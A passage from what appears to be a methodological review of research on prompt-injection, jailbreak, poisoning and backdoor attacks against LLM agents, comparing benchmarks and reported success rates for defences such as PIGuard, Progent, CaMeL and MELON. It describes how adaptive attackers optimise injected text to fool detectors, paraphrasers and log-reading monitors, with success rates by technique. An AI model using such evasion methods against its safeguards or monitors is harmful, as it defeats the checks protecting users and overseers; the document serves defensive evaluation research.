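Classifying the papers involved more judgement. Ling and colleagues label a paper "planning" if it concerns how an agent breaks up a task, and "decision" if it concerns how the agent commits to one action. They count 227 papers under planning and 166 under decision, with many under both. Reviewers often test such labels by having two people classify the same papers separately and measuring how often they agree. Ling and colleagues did not keep separate classifications, so they report no agreement rate. The exact counts could easily change if another team classified the papers.

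Assessing the quality of each study is harder still. Kim and colleagues favour papers from leading conferences, which is a rough filter, but a conference's reputation is weak evidence that a particular experiment used a strong attacker. Ling and colleagues distinguish between how often researchers study a topic, how strong the evidence on it is, and how much it matters in real use. Their counts directly measure how often a topic is studied, but they do not score the strength of each paper's evidence. A useful score would cover the number of distinct scenarios, how many attempts the attacker was allowed, whether the attacker could adapt to the defence, and whether anyone had checked the judge against human verdicts.

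### Why averaging the rates would not help

A meta-analysis, in the strict sense, combines the results of several studies into one estimate. If study i reports a success rate p_i from n_i independent cases, the variance of that rate is about p_i(1 − p_i)/n_i. The simplest method weights each study by one divided by this variance, so larger studies usually count for more.

None of these reviews gives a pooled success rate. The coding-assistant review calls its synthesis a meta-analysis, but its main finding, that adaptive attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against leading defences, is a threshold with no weights or margin of error. Ferrag and colleagues list their eight rates without combining them. Wang and colleagues and Kim and colleagues classify papers, and Ling and colleagues say that their counts are descriptive.

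Pooling would be a mistake in any case, as two hypothetical studies show. In one, 80 of 100 attacks succeed, and in the other, 100 of 1,000 do. Weighting each study by the inverse of its variance gives weights of 625 and about 11,100, and a pooled rate of 13.7% with a 95% margin of error of about 1.8 points. That range is narrow, but it excludes the success rates of both studies, 80% and 10%.

The usual remedy is a random-effects model, which assumes that the true rate differs from study to study and adds an estimate of that spread to each study's variance. For the same two studies, it gives a pooled rate of about 45%, with a margin of about 69 points either way, which covers every possible rate from 0% to 100%. If one study gave attackers 50 tries against an unprotected agent and the other gave them a single try against a protected one, the two rates measure different things, and their average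 doesn't estimate either.

A reviewer could still group studies with the same unit, attacker and attempt budget, but would first have to record those details. Ling and colleagues recorded each paper's benchmark and metrics, but their list of recorded items does not include the success rate itself or the attempt budget.

Of the 247 papers reviewed, 129 report the ASR, 22 report utility, 13 the false-positive rate, eight the delay a defence adds, and seven its cost. A pooled ASR would leave out these other measures, yet a defence that blocks every action has an ASR of zero and is useless. Most of the papers don't give the figures a reviewer would need to compare a defence's benefits with its drawbacks.

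### Ferrag and colleagues' eight success rates

Ferrag and colleagues' table lists the author, year, attack and rate for each of eight studies. The third and fourth columns below add the kind of attack and what the attacker has to control.

| Attack | Success rate | Kind of attack | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive indirect prompt injection | At least 50% | Injection | Content that the agent reads |
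| Active environment injection | 93% | Injection | Part of the environment of an agent on a phone |
| Compositional instruction attack | Over 95% | Jailbreak | The user's request |
| Jailbreak fuzzing | Over 90% | Jailbreak | The user's request |
| Graph of Attacks with Pruning | 92% | Jailbreak | The user's request |
| Retrieval poisoning | 90% | Poisoning | Documents in a database |
| Composite backdoor | 100% | Backdoor | The model, before anyone uses it |
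| Encrypted multi-backdoor | About 100% | Backdoor | The model or agent, before anyone uses it |

"Success" means different things in different rows of the table, so the rates can't show that backdoors are the worst threat or that indirect injection is the mildest. A jailbreak succeeds when the model produces forbidden text. Retrieval poisoning typically succeeds when the model repeats a false answer that the attacker planted. A backdoor's rate is the share of cases in which the trigger works once it is present, and it doesn't measure how hard it was to plant the backdoor or to get the trigger into the model's input.

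The table also does not show whether a defence was in place. Its lowest rate is for adaptive injections, which got past existing defences in over half of cases, according to the accompanying text.

The numbers also differ in kind. Three of them are minimums ("at least" or "over"). The table lists 93% for phone agents without a qualifier, but the accompanying text has "up to" 93%, so it is a best case for the attacker. The table omits how many attempts each attacker was allowed, how many cases were tested and which models were attacked. The column averages 89% if the minimums are treated as exact rates, but that average does not describe the situation of an attacker in any of the studies.

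Ferrag and colleagues present the table as an illustration of how vulnerable agents are. It shows that researchers have found several kinds of successful attack, but it can't show how often a typical attack would succeed against an agent, because it lists only attacks that worked.

The abstract of the journal version, accepted by *ICT Express* in 2025, adds that experts reviewed the framework and that Ferrag and colleagues compared it with real incidents and public databases of software flaws. These checks are good support for the categories, since they suggest that the categories match problems people have encountered. Making the eight rates comparable would still require going back to each experiment.

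### What Wang and colleagues' counts show about testing

Wang and colleagues classify attack papers by how the attacker produces the text. Of the 37 papers, 23 use heuristic methods: 16 use hand-written templates, four hide instructions in encodings or file layouts, and three have a language model write the attack. The other 14 use optimisation, six with gradient-based methods and eight with evolutionary or sampling searches.

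They argue that defences and benchmarks have not kept up with this shift, because researchers still test them mainly on heuristic templates. A defence can then look strong because it recognises familiar wording, even though nobody has tested it against text that a program has tuned to get past it.

Readers can check the count of 14 out of 37 in a table, but the claim about defences comes without a count of how many of the 41 defence papers used optimised attacks. Although the claim is plausible, given how many papers still rely on AgentDojo's standard template, readers can't tell whether "mainly" means 60% of the defence papers or 95%.

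The share of papers using optimisation also doesn't measure how strong the attacks are. In Hofer and colleagues' comparison, for example, the gradient search did much worse than the search guided by language models. A defence paper that added one weak gradient attack to its tests would help to close the gap that Wang and colleagues describe, but it would give little more assurance that the defence works. It matters more whether the attacker tuned the text against that particular defence, and how many tries the attacker had.

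Their other counts suggest that realistic attackers already receive a good deal of attention. In 28 of the 37 attack papers, the attacker sees only what the system outputs or does, as an outsider would with a commercial product. In 20, the injection is indirect. Coverage of attackers' goals is weaker. In 30 papers the attacker aims to change what the system does, in four to leak data, and in only two to disrupt service, for instance by making a model reason at great length.

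The 41 defence papers have a similar gap, as none protects against attacks that exhaust an agent's time or budget. Wang and colleagues place 18 of them at the level of text, seven at the level of the model and 16 at the level of execution. All 41 try to prevent unauthorised actions, and 17 also protect confidential data. A table of success rates drawn from these papers would not cover attacks on an agent's time or budget, however low the rates were.

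The number of papers that propose a defence is also a poor guide to how many agents use it. Kim and colleagues checked six open-source agents, in versions from around the end of their search, against ten types of defence. All six had some check on outputs and some monitoring. None had information-flow tracking, although the review lists nine published systems for it, and none had formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system obeys a stated rule. Besides counting, Wang and colleagues ran eight defences themselves on a new benchmark, AgentPI.

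### Checking the coding-assistant review against its sources

The 2026 review of coding assistants includes a table of how often adaptive attacks bypass named defences, which the larger reviews mostly leave out. It credits these rates to Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 published defences. Several entries do not match the first version of their paper, from October 2025.

| Defence | Rate in the coding-assistant review | Rate in Nasr and colleagues' first version |
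|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 89% | 71% at most, across four models |
| Model Armor | 78% | 90% on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| TaskTracker | Listed | Not tested |

PIGuard and Model Armor are both filters that try to detect injections before the agent acts on them. Nasr and colleagues ran each filter with four models, and their search attack beat Model Armor in 90%, 56%, 82% and 82% of scenarios. The average is 77.5%, which rounds to 78%, so averaging may explain the Model Armor mismatch. The same calculation for PIGuard gives 61%, so averaging can't explain the 89%.

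The two errors are in opposite directions, and the review is still right that an attacker who adapts can get past both filters most of the time. But it ranks the filters in the wrong order. Its table shows PIGuard as the weaker filter, whereas in the original experiment PIGuard let through fewer attacks than Model Armor on all four models. A developer who used the review to choose between them on security alone would therefore choose Model Armor, the weaker of the two.

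The comparison depends on which version of Nasr and colleagues' paper the review used. The paper is in the programme of the 2026 USENIX Security conference, and papers often change between preprint and publication. The review cites the 2025 preprint, so its table probably doesn't use figures that appear only in the conference version.

The review also overstates the overall results, saying that Nasr and colleagues bypassed all 12 defences with success rates above 90%. Their abstract claims rates above 90% for most of the 12, and PIGuard, at 71%, is one of the exceptions.

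The review goes further in its conclusion, where it says that adaptive attacks bypass over 90% of published defences. This presents a share of attacks as a share of defences. By October 2025, Kim and colleagues alone had found 60 papers that propose defence methods, so even 12 complete failures would equal only a fifth of that number. Nasr and colleagues also left out defences that plan an agent's tool calls before it reads outside text, because their attacks could not have worked in most of the chosen scenarios. The review nevertheless treats the result as a limit on how secure any defence can be.

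### Where the 85% comes from

The figure of 85% has two meanings in the coding-assistant review. In the abstract, adaptive attacks have a success rate above 85% against leading defences, while in the conclusion, 85% of identified attacks compromise at least one major platform.

The source of the second meaning is clear, because the review attributes almost the same statement to MCPSecBench, a benchmark for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. MCPSecBench covers 17 types of attack, and over 85% of them (at least 15) compromised at least one major platform. The figure in the abstract probably comes from MCPSecBench too, but the benchmark's figure is the share of attack types that worked on at least one platform, not an attack success rate.

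An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose testers try 17 types of attack on three platforms, which makes 51 combinations. Fifteen types work on exactly one platform each, though not necessarily the same one, and the other two never work. Then 88% of the types compromise at least one platform, but only 15 of the 51 combinations (29%) ever work. If each working combination succeeds in one try out of ten, and testers try every combination equally often, about 3% of all attempts succeed.

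All three figures describe the same results. The 88% is useful for judging how many kinds of attack deserve attention, but it would mislead a company that uses one of the platforms and wants to know how often an attack on it would work. The figure also grows as testers add platforms, even if no platform becomes less secure, because each new one gives every attack type another chance to be counted. Since it concerns platforms, it can't support a claim about attackers who adapt to leading defences.

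The review's simpler counts are also inconsistent. It gives the number of attack techniques as 42 in one place and 31 in another, and the number of defences as both 18 and 12. The differences may come from separate drafts or from different rules for grouping similar items, but they make it unclear whether the claim that most defences achieve "less than 50% mitigation" refers to 18 defences or 12.

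Its security ratings for three coding assistants have yet another basis, which is judgement about the products' design. It rates Claude Code's vulnerability as low, GitHub Copilot's as high and Cursor's as critical. The reasons include whether the product asks for confirmation before using a tool, whether it isolates third-party tools, how carefully its marketplace reviews extensions and, for Copilot, a single known flaw. These are sensible things to check, but a "low" rating does not mean that anyone measured a low attack success rate.

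The catalogue of techniques may still help a developer decide what to test, but the percentages need checking against the original experiments before anyone quotes them.

### Which results reach a review

Even if a reviewer copies every number correctly, the sample is still selected, because researchers have little reason to write up attacks or defences that failed. Reported attack success rates therefore tend to be high in attack papers and low in defence papers.

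Alongside high ASRs for attacks, the coding-assistant review reports low ones for defences. It gives an ASR below 2% for StruQ, a training method, but notes that this figure covers only attacks without optimisation. For Progent, which restricts tool calls, it reports a fall from 41.2% to 2.2%. High and low rates like these don't contradict each other, because they come from different attackers, chosen by teams that had reason to want either a high rate for their attack or a low rate for their defence.

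Selection can also raise the reported success rate within a single paper. Suppose a team has ten attacks, each with a true success rate of 50%. The team tests each attack on its own random set of 40 scenarios and publishes the best result. By chance, the results would vary with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, and the highest of the ten would average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The published rate would therefore average about 62%, although all ten attacks are equally effective. A team can avoid this by choosing the best attack on one set of scenarios and measuring it on another, as the US and UK government testers did with their new attacks on AgentDojo.

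Medical reviewers look for missing studies by checking whether small studies report larger effects than big ones. If they do, small studies that found weaker effects have probably gone unpublished. Ferrag and colleagues' table can't be checked this way because it does not give the size of each study. Even with the sizes, the result would be hard to interpret, since small tests often use stronger and more expensive attacks, which would produce the same pattern even if no papers were missing.

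Some of the selection also pushes published rates down, because criminals and intelligence agencies do not publish their methods. The coding-assistant review notes that the most capable attackers may never disclose a success. Published rates can therefore be too high for typical attacks and too low for the most capable attackers.

Of the 247 papers that Ling and colleagues collected, 169 are preprints, including 47 of the 66 attack papers and 48 of the 64 defence papers. Preprints make results available quickly, which matters in a young field, but their figures can change between versions. If a review does not name the version it cites, its figures may be impossible to check a year later.

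### How many experiments stand behind the agreement

Several reviews broadly agree that attackers who adapt can beat many current defences. Their citations suggest that they rely on some of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had drawn on different ones.

Ferrag and colleagues support their claim about adaptive injections with one paper. Kim and colleagues write that adaptive attacks often bypass model-based detectors, and cite two papers. The coding-assistant review relies heavily on Nasr and colleagues. That makes about four papers across the three reviews, or fewer if any citations overlap.

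Reviews also draw on other reviews. The 247 papers that Ling and colleagues collected include 32 surveys, which is reasonable for a map of the literature but would count some results twice if anyone used the collection to estimate success rates. The coding-assistant review cites Ferrag and colleagues' survey. It also calls multi-agent pipelines a promising direction and cites Hossain and colleagues, but doesn't give the size of their test. Their 0% success rate came from two multi-agent designs tested on 15 attack cases each.

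Even separate experiments often use the same benchmark. Ling and colleagues found AgentDojo in 30 papers and InjecAgent, the next most common agent benchmark, in 11. Nasr and colleagues used AgentDojo scenarios for most of the defences they attacked. Florian Tramèr, one of AgentDojo's creators, co-wrote that paper and Hofer and colleagues' comparison of automated attacks. This overlap is not improper, and a shared benchmark makes some comparisons easier. But if AgentDojo's tasks are unusually easy or hard to hijack, every paper that uses them will have the same error, and repeating the experiment on AgentDojo will not reveal it.

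## Reviews and benchmarks that test attacks and defences side by side

Published rates are easier to compare when one team tests every defence with the same model, tasks and attacks. Wang and colleagues did this with AgentPI, the benchmark from their review, and several other teams ran similar tests between late 2025 and mid-2026.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

AgentPI consists of context-dependent tasks, in which the right next step depends on what the agent finds along the way. For example, a user tells a banking agent to transfer money only if the account holds more than $5,000. The account holds $100, but an attacker has planted text in a description field that misrepresents the balance. If the agent relies on that text, it makes the transfer the user asked for even though the condition isn't met. A defence that only checks whether the user authorised a transfer will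 allow it.

The benchmark has five types of task, each with a matching attack.

| Attack | What the user asks for | What the attacker's text does |
|---|---|---|
| Action switching | A named tool for the next step | Gets the agent to call a different tool |
| Parameter manipulation | An action that uses a value from a document | Replaces the value, such as an account number |
| Branch divergence | An action only if a condition holds | Fakes the facts behind the condition |
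| Reasoning corruption | A comparison or calculation | Asserts a false result |
| Delegation exploitation | Following the instructions in a particular source | Adds harmful instructions to that source |

Each attack has 10 cases in each of four simulated settings (banking, travel, office and Slack), for 200 in total across all attacks. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences, all with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model was no longer the state of the art when their paper came out in February 2026, although they describe it that way.

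Four of the defences act on the text: repeating the user's request, marking outside content with delimiters, paraphrasing that content, and adding a defensive instruction to the prompt. The other four act on tool calls. Progent checks permissions, and AgentDojo's tool filter chooses tools in advance. Task Shield uses extra models to judge whether each call serves the user's task. Melon runs the agent a second time with a neutral prompt in place of the user's request. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it probably came from the outside text.

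Progent and Melon cut the success rates of action switching and delegation exploitation to near zero. They did little against the other three attacks because they check whether an action is allowed, not whether the data or reasoning behind it is sound. Wang and colleagues report no significant improvement over the undefended agent on those three. However, one line of their paper seems to put success rates for the two reasoning attacks below 50% with defences and above 70% without, which would be a worthwhile reduction. Each rate comes from only 40 cases, so the margin of error near 50% is about 15 points either way. AgentPI can distinguish a defence that stops nearly all attacks from one that stops few, but it can't rank defences that are a few points apart.

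The text-level defences barely changed utility but gave little protection. With Progent, utility fell below 0.3, meaning the agent completed fewer than three in ten legitimate tasks. Some of Progent's low ASR may therefore come from the agent stopping work before an attack could succeed.

Wang and colleagues also judged, based on design, that 34 of the 41 defences in their review cannot support context-dependent tasks. Most of the 34 treat the user's original words as the only source of authority, so they can't handle a request to do whatever a file says. At least five of them could support such tasks if a person approved some steps. But the count may overstate how many of the other seven defences, which include Progent, can support these tasks.

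Ma and colleagues sorted user tasks by how much the user specified, and found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and deferred to whatever was in the content.

### How blocking everything can look like security

*AgentDyn* reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. A defence that ignored all outside instructions and failed those six tasks would lose only about 6 percentage points of utility on AgentDojo. But it would fail all 60 of AgentDyn's tasks, which require such changes and depend on helpful outside instructions, such as a checkout page asking the user to log in.

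Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, tested several of the same defences on AgentDojo. The table compares their results with AgentDyn's. Both teams used GPT-4o and AgentDojo's standard attack template. The utility figures are for runs without an attack.

| Defence | Utility, AgentDojo | Utility, AgentDyn | ASR, AgentDojo | ASR, AgentDyn |
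|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 53.3% | 47.7% | 37.8% |
| Tool filter | 70.1% | 8.3% | 6.8% | 4.2% |
| Progent, with rules written by a model | 77.3% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 59.8% | 0% | 1.4% | 0% |

(AgentDyn's account of why Progent failed suggests that a model wrote the rules there too.)

All three defences had a lower ASR on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo, but only because the agents completed almost no tasks. CaMeL, which fixes its plan before reading outside text, had zero ASR and zero utility with all 12 models.

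Two filters, ProtectAI's detector and PIGuard, mistook helpful instructions for injections, and with GPT-4o they left utility at 0% and 10%. PromptGuard 2, a small classifier from Meta, kept utility at 60% when there was no attack, but under attack utility fell to 21% and the ASR was still 27%. When this filter detects an injection, it discards the whole tool result, including any information the task needs, so an attacker can disrupt the task just by triggering the filter.

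Meta SecAlign 70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Meta trained to resist injections, had the best balance between completing tasks and resisting attacks. It completed 55% of tasks, with an ASR of 9.0%, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo. The ordinary Llama model had an ASR of 11.9%. The training probably improved resistance by more than this 3-point difference, because the ordinary model completed only 10% of its users' tasks, and an agent that weak will often fail at the attacker's task too.

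AgentDyn also told every agent to finish its task without asking for confirmation, because agents kept stopping to ask. This was necessary for an automatic test, but it removed a safeguard that a real product could keep.

### One model on three benchmarks

Ji and colleagues tested nine defences on the benchmarks AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench (ASB) and InjecAgent. All ran on GPT-4o except Meta SecAlign 8B, which is itself a smaller, modified Llama model. The overall average attack success rate (ASR) was 23.7% for undefended GPT-4o. It fell to 9.1% with LlamaFirewall, which uses a second model to check whether the agent's actions match the task. The average was 2.7% with Melon, 0.4% with Task Shield and 0.1% with IsolateGPT, which plans first and then gives each tool to a separate model.

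Progent's attack success rate was zero with handwritten rules, which, according to Ji and colleagues, incorporated a lot of prior knowledge. With rules written by a model, the rate averaged 4.6%. The difference is due more to the skill of the rule writer than to the design of the defence.

The averages also depend on how much weight each benchmark gets. Ji and colleagues' figures match an average that weights every run equally, so ASB makes up about 63% of the total. CaMeL has a lower ASR than the tool filter on AgentDojo (1.2% against 2.4%, averaged over four attack templates) but a higher one on ASB (7.2% against 6.4%), which makes it slightly worse overall. ASB includes attackers' tools that imitate legitimate ones, which makes it hard to choose the right tools in advance. CaMeL was also at a disadvantage because the team switched off every part that needs manual configuration. InjecAgent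 hardly separates the defences, since even the undefended agent had an ASR of only 2.7% there.

Ji and colleagues probably reused an older AgentDojo result as their undefended baseline, so the defended and undefended systems were not tested on the same set of cases. The rates for LlamaFirewall and CaMeL all correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 949, while those for undefended GPT-4o fit only a total of 629, the size of the benchmark's first release. The undefended rate of 47.7% for the standard template also matches AgentDojo's original leaderboard. This hardly matters when a defence cuts the ASR from 48% to 4%, but it is one more reason not to read much into differences of a point or less.

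Their logs of failed defences support AgentPI's finding about manipulated data. In one case, the user asked an agent protected by CaMeL to adjust a rent payment according to a landlord's notice. An attacker had inserted a different account number into the notice. CaMeL followed its plan, calling the right tools in the right order, and sent the money to the attacker.

### What the defences cost in time and utility

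Both teams measured running time, which the table gives as a percentage of the undefended agent's.

| Defence | AgentPI, GPT-4o-mini | AgentDojo, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | 311% | 346% |
| Melon | 192% | 277% |
| Tool filter | 84% | 86% |
| Progent | 79% | 79% (handwritten rules) |

The order is the same in both tests. Task Shield and Melon are slow because they call a model again to check the agent's work. Wang and colleagues attribute Progent's speed to early refusals, which fits its low utility on AgentPI. But Progent was just as fast on AgentDojo, where it completed 72% of tasks, so refusals probably don't fully explain its speed. Progent's time rose to 328% when a model wrote its rules.

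The two teams report very different token use for Task Shield. On AgentPI, it used 1.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. Ji and colleagues report about 62 times as many tokens overall. Neither paper explains the gap, and anyone paying by the token would need to measure token use again.

Task Shield was slow, but it did not reduce utility on AgentDojo. The agent completed 83.5% of tasks with it and 80.4% without a defence, a difference of three tasks out of 97. Utility did not fall despite false alarms on 75% of the office tasks, because Task Shield responds to a suspicious call by prompting the agent to reconsider. Most of the other defences that check calls block suspicious ones. IsolateGPT had a lower average ASR than Task Shield but completed only 37% of tasks.

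### Comparing kinds of attack

*AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) compares ten categories of attack, with 25 prompts each, on a simulated e-mail assistant. It tests them against four tiers of defence: none, a keyword filter, a filter that also looks for suspicious structure, and one that also checks the intent of the message. Averaged over the ten categories, the success rate falls from 100% with no defence to 56%, 43% and 36% with each successive tier.

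| Category | Success rate at the strongest tier |
|---|---|
| Obfuscation (encoded or disguised text) | 76% |
| Splitting the text into several parts | 52% |
| Flattery and promises of reward | 48% |
| Emotional appeals | 44% |
| False signals that the task is finished | 32% |
| Threats | 32% |
| Fictional framing | 28% |
| Direct orders to ignore instructions | 24% |
| Wrapping the attack in code or data formats | 16% |
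| Giving the model a new persona | 12% |

The paper includes 95% confidence intervals, which are wide because each category has only 25 prompts. Obfuscation's 76% is 19 of 25 prompts, and an exact interval runs from about 55% to 91%. Its rate is clearly higher than the persona attack's, but its lead over splitting could be due to chance.

A more serious problem is that these rates measure only whether a prompt gets past the filter, which is why every attack succeeds 100% of the time without a defence. No language model ever processes the prompt, so an attack that counts as a success might still fail completely against a real model. The success rate of obfuscation attacks also rises from 72% at the third tier to 76% at the fourth, which is odd because the fourth supposedly keeps all the checks of the third, and adding a check can't unblock a prompt.

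The study's 97.6% success rate for obfuscation combined with an emotional appeal comes from a formula. If the two attacks' separate success rates are 0.76 and 0.44, the formula gives 0.76 + 0.44 − 0.76 × 0.44, or 87%, and then adds an assumed "synergy bonus" of 11 points. The formula counts the combination as a success if either attack alone would have passed. But a filter that blocks messages containing either obfuscation or an emotional appeal would pass only those that evade both checks. If the checks were independent, that would be 0.76 × 0.44, or 33%.

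Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested GPT-4o-mini as an assistant that reads security logs. An attacker needs no special access to reach such an assistant, because a server logs parts of every request, including text the attacker chose. The assistant had to classify log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. It had no tools, so it was not a full agent. An attack succeeded if it hid or played down a real intrusion.

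The test covered every combination of four kinds of attack, three tasks and four set-ups, with 120 malicious log entries for each. On average, attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time with a bare prompt and 17.3% when the prompt marked the log fields as untrusted data. Adding a keyword filter to the marking lowered the rate to 13.2%. Using the marking without the filter, but restricting the assistant to a few fixed answers, lowered it to 11.8%.

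These averages hide large differences between attacks. With the bare prompt, false claims of authority, such as a note that seems to come from an administrator, caused 68% of malicious entries to be classified as harmless. The rate was 15% with marked fields, 22% with the filter and 33% with fixed answers, so the set-up with the best average did worse against this attack than marked fields. For summaries, fake formatting that imitated the end of the log succeeded 96% of the time with the bare prompt and 38% with fixed answers. With the bare prompt, the summaries from successful attacks left out the intrusion or softened it but never explicitly labelled it harmless, so a monitor looking for wrong labels would have missed them all.

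Direct orders and obfuscated text never succeeded in Pandey and Bhujang's classification task. Obfuscation is the best attack in AttackEval, but the two studies use the word differently. AttackEval includes text that a model would have to decode, while Pandey and Bhujang only put a prefix on readable text to make it look encoded.

They also built a simulated assistant, calibrated on earlier research, and compared it with the real model. For direct orders against a bare prompt on the classification task, the simulation predicted a 92% success rate, but the real rate was zero. Across each task's 16 combinations, the correlation between predicted and real rates was only 0.22 to 0.47. AttackEval uses a different simulation, but these results are a good reason to treat its ranking as a hypothesis until someone repeats the test with real models.

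### Where the order holds and where it changes

The studies broadly agree that fixed attacks succeed least often against defences that restrict or check tool calls, and that adding reminders or delimiters to the prompt is weak protection. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also found reminders and delimiters weak in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*. They tested six simple defences on nine small and medium-sized open models, using AgentDojo's banking suite. Without a defence, the models' hijack rates ranged from 82% to 100%, and the defences made little difference. Repeating the user's request raised the rate for Qwen3-14B by about 1 point, although with 576 cases that could easily be chance.

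The absolute rates that Zhu and colleagues report are harder to reconcile with other work. They measured a hijack rate of 100% for Llama 3 8B, while Ji and colleagues measured an average ASR of 6% on AgentDojo for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues used one of AgentDojo's four environments and changed the attacks, which may explain some of the gap, but it is so large that the two teams probably also counted successes differently.

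Within the prompt-level group, the order depends on the model. These are AgentDyn's success rates for the standard template:

| Model | No defence | Repeating the request | Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 31.2% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 23.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22.7% | 25.7% | 27.7% |

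Repeating the request was clearly better for GPT-4o-mini, while Spotlighting, which marks outside text, was clearly better for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither helped with Qwen3 235B. A developer therefore can't choose between the two defences based on a test of another company's model.

The ranking of stronger defences also changes with the model. One of them, DRIFT, also plans in advance but can approve changes to the plan. In AgentDyn, it had a higher ASR than Progent with Llama 3.3 70B (5.9% against 0.5%) but a much lower one with Qwen3-Coder (0.7% against 11.2%). Ji and colleagues repeated their tests with the open model DeepSeek-V3 and describe the trends as consistent. This is fair for broad groups of defences, but the ranking of individual defences changed. On AgentDojo with the standard template, Task Shield went from fifth of eight with GPT-4o (2.1%) to last with DeepSeek-V3 (11.1%),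 while the tool filter went from last to third. The rank correlation between the two models' results is only about 0.4.

The setting can matter as much as the model. With GPT-4o-mini, PromptGuard 2 cut the success rate of AgentDyn's attacks from 41% to zero on tasks involving the code-hosting site GitHub, but only from 80% to 79.5% on everyday errands. The overall rate with PromptGuard 2 was 28.5%, which is far from the rate in either setting.

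These attacks rarely succeed against newer models even without a defence, so they are of little use for comparing defences on those models. In AgentDyn, the standard template succeeded against undefended GPT-5-mini in 0.4% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 0.9% and GPT-5.1 in 5.0%. The testers suspect that developers have trained such models on the template. The testers' handwritten attacks for the benchmark's scenarios raised the rates only to 2.1%, 3.0% and 5.6%, and the testers describe these attacks as weak against the latest models. On this evidence, adding CaMeL to Claude Sonnet 4.5 would lower the standard template's ASR by less than 1 point and reduce the share of completed tasks from 72% to zero.

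## Published defences tested again by attackers who adapt

Since early 2025, several teams have attacked published defences again, this time revising the attack until it worked or they ran out of tries. Most of the defences did far worse than in the papers that introduced them.

### Eight defences and an attacker with full access

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences on 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark. Three of the defences were detectors, four altered the agent's input, and one trained the model to ignore injections. In half of the cases the attacker wanted one harmful action, such as a payment, and in the other half the agent had to look up private data and then send it to the attacker. The agents ran on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B.

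The attacker had the agent's weights, the detector's weights and all the prompts. The team mostly used GCG, the gradient search, and changed its objective to suit each defence. Against a detector, the team optimised text to make the agent call the attacker's tool and the detector label the text harmless. One filter rejects text that a language model scores as improbable, which catches GCG's gibberish, so the team switched to AutoDAN, a related search that produces readable text. Against a defence that paraphrases its input, the team optimised one string to steer the agent and a second to make the paraphraser reproduce the first.

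Every defence let through more than 50% of the attacks. A trained detector flagged 61% of InjecAgent's original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

Adaptation explains only part of the rise to over 50% on the Llama agent. The original attacks succeeded only 9% of the time there even with no defence, so much of the rise must come from optimised text being stronger than a plain instruction. Zhan and colleagues separated the two effects for two of the defences by also testing GCG strings optimised against an undefended agent. Tailoring the attack to the defence clearly mattered in both cases. Against the filter for improbable text on Vicuna, the adapted strings succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 24% for the unadapted ones. Against paraphrasing on Llama, the rates were 54% for the adapted strings and 8% for the unadapted ones.

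The attacks succeeded less often when the agent had to take two steps, as in data theft, because the search optimised only the agent's next step. Averaged over the defences on Llama, the success rate was 87% for single-action cases and 57% for data thefts.

Zhan and colleagues list other limits. An outsider rarely has the weights of a commercial agent, and they attacked each defence alone and did not measure utility. With 100 cases, the margin of error near 50% is about 10 points either way, so the true rates behind the lowest results may be somewhat under half.

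### Twelve defences and up to 800 queries

Seven months later, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, choosing for each the method they thought most likely to work. They used reinforcement learning for the four tests that did not involve agents. The attacking model had five tries per session and received the defended system's response and a score after each. The team ran 32 sessions for every sample.

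Two of those four defences are meant to stop jailbreaks. RPO, which adds an optimised protective prompt, failed 98% of the time against reinforcement learning and 96% against a gradient search. Circuit Breakers, a training method, failed every time. The other two are meant to stop prompt injection. StruQ failed in every case, although the attacker only had to make the model print a fixed phrase. Data Sentinel hides a secret key in a test prompt and flags any input that stops the model from repeating it. The attacker got past it and switched the model from one classification task to another, with over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task. None of these results measures how often someone could hijack an agent's tools.

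The team tested the other eight defences on AgentDojo against both a search program and human attackers. It picked 80 scenarios from the Slack, travel and workspace environments and left out banking, which it considered less realistic. In each round of the search, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a selection of past attempts and wrote eight new ones, and a second model scored each result from 1 to 10. The program kept the best attempts of different lengths and styles to avoid narrowing the search too early, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. The team did not test designs that plan before reading outside text.

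The table gives results for five of the defences on two models. The static rate is for AgentDojo's standard template. The median is the number of queries needed for the first success, excluding scenarios in which the search never succeeded.

| Defence | Model | Static ASR | Search ASR | Median queries | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
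| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 73.5 | 76% |
| Repeating the request | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Repeating the request | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 69% | 38 | 75% |
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PromptGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 45 | 77% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PIGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 49% | 82 | 54% |
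| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
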